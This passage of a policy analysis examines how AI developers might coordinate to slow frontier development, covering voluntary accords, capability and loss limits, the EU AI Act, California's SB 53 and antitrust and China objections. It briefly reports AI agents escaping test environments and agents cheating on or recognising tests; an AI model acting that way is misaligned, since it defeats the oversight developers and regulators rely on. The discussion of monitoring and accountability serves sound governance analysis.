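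OpenAI set the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The August pause shows OpenAI sometimes follows its own rules at some expense, but it could change those rules before its next model reaches the threshold.

### Agreements among developers

If each company fears losing ground by slowing down alone, a rule that applies to all of them should make caution cheaper. The main agreements, proposals and laws differ in what they demand:

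| | Limits speed | Requires tests | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | No | None |
| White House Accord | No | Internal checks and outside audits, voluntarily | None |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Yes, if developers agreed to it | Evidence of safeguards before each new limit | No outside enforcer named |
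| EU AI Act | No, but regulators can restrict a model | Yes, for the most capable models | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No | Those in the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US pre-release review | No fixed limit | Government review, voluntarily | None for staying out |

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

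The signatories asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies that would prefer to slow down together may fail to do so because each doubts the others. A public statement by their senior researchers could reduce that doubt. The letter is weak evidence of what the companies would do, since the signatories gave up little by signing it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios.

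In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on developers to immediately negotiate a common limit on how fast they develop AI, which outsiders could verify. The lawmakers had sponsored what they consider the three strongest state laws on advanced AI, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

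On 29 September, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and representatives of Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models in training and in use, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

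This structure addresses a weakness in the Hugging Face case, in which staff saw warnings and let the test continue. An auditor or director who read the same alerts might have insisted on stopping the test. But the companies choose what to monitor, and the accord sets no minimum length of testing and no level of risk at which a launch must stop. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Gan expects it to have no effect on the speed of the race.

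Public opinion may add some pressure to comply. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Basu reports that OpenAI said on the day of the signing that it would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it still faced investors' expectations.

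The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which could help a developer avoid a fault that a rival has already found. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google, Meta and the US government did not take part.

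### A limit on ability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the only proposal of the four that would directly limit speed. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want developers to agree on how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested that the limits could rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

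The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes Pachocki's plan, under which developers would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. It also gives OpenAI's figures for loss, a measure of prediction error, on private code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems.

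A loss limit like this has two advantages over the thresholds in most frameworks. A developer can calculate the loss early in a model's development, before spending money on later training or promising a launch date. The result is also easier to agree on than whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon, because a loss of 0.75 is below a limit of 0.76.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and explaining why the measure would not work by itself. Each developer tests its models on different code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company may correspond to a different number at another. The loss also does not measure what a model learns after the first stage of training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. He argued that if developers capped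 only the first stage, they would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief.

An outside evaluator could overcome one of his objections by keeping a secret collection of text and scoring every developer's models on it, which would put them on one scale. The other objection is harder to overcome, because a company could still make a capped model much more capable in later training. A workable limit would probably also need tests of the finished model, which would face the same difficulties as other tests of agents that cheat or recognise a test.

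Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer, whereas Kaplan wants evaluators to work inside the companies. Verification matters because a developer that secretly breaks the limit would gain the most from everyone else's restraint. Altman and Brockman offer some evidence of good faith, writing that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". If that is true, the company paused again within weeks of releasing Astra.

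### What the law can enforce

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Developers of the most capable models have to test them and reduce serious risks, and can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice.

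At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the full fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. In the earlier illustration, a delayed launch might cost $9 million a day, so the fine would equal roughly seven months of delay. A company that expected the full fine would therefore have little to gain by skipping four weeks of tests. But it might not expect that fine, because the Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing.

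California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026 and lets companies decide more for themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A developer can therefore face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which used to be only a broken promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the same illustrative launch would earn back in less than three hours, and the bad publicity would probably cost the developer more.

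SB 53 also has a gap because a company can lower its standards and then comply with the lower ones. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that regulators should instead require a list of every change, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without revealing that it has dropped a particular test.

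The law has brought at least one risk back into OpenAI's safety documents. When the company revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped pre-release tests for manipulation. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code, and this framework covers harmful manipulation, among other risks. Covering the risk in a document doesn't show how thoroughly OpenAI now tests for it.

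In the United States, federal review before release is officially voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, explain that on 2 June Trump ordered agencies to design a framework under which developers would involve the government before a wider release. Leading companies agreed to the framework at the White House in early August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that participation was optional.

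A developer that ignores the government may have its product blocked. Fortune (2026) reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those restrictions were export controls, which are mandatory. This gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but because the rules are unpublished, it is hard for anyone else to judge whether officials demand good tests or treat rivals equally.

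### Objections to common rules

An agreement to delay product releases can look like a cartel, because customers lose the benefit of competition while the companies keep their prices up, and a safety motive is not automatically a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that rivals cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A court could reject the same defence from AI developers who privately agreed to wait a month before each launch.

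AI companies face a smaller antitrust risk if they agree on how to test or share reports of dangerous faults, and leave each company free to choose its own launch date. If they want to agree on a limit to how quickly they launch products, they would be legally safer with the government involved. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets federal officials approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also write the limit into law, which would remove the need for an agreement.

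Large companies may also support rules that hurt smaller competitors more. OpenAI can afford several outside auditors, a team to deal with regulators, and monitoring that adds 20% to some of its computing, but a start-up may not be able to. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI developers are unhappy about the secret review framework. The largest companies attended the meeting and know the terms, while a newcomer cannot tell whether its next model will need a review or how long one would take.

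Publishing the thresholds would remove much of that disadvantage, and lawmakers can exempt companies whose models pose little danger. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A limit on how capable models can be would restrict the leading companies first, since smaller rivals could keep improving until they reached it. A leader that expected a rival to overtake it would also benefit from such a limit, which is a good reason for someone other than the leaders to set it.

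In Washington, the most influential objection to a slowdown by American companies is that it would let China take the lead. Axios reports that developers and policymakers fear this as Chinese open-weight models catch up. In early December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leading closed models by 93 days. A four-week pause would use up about 30% of that lead, and several such pauses, or one long one, could use up all of it.

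That estimate assumes that Chinese developers would keep the same pace whatever American companies did. If they learn partly from studying released American models, a delay would slow them too, and better protection against theft would help preserve the American lead during a pause. But no American precaution can stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model. The White House Accord covers only American companies, and China has not signed the Paris Call, so neither could sustain a long slowdown without a separate agreement with Beijing.
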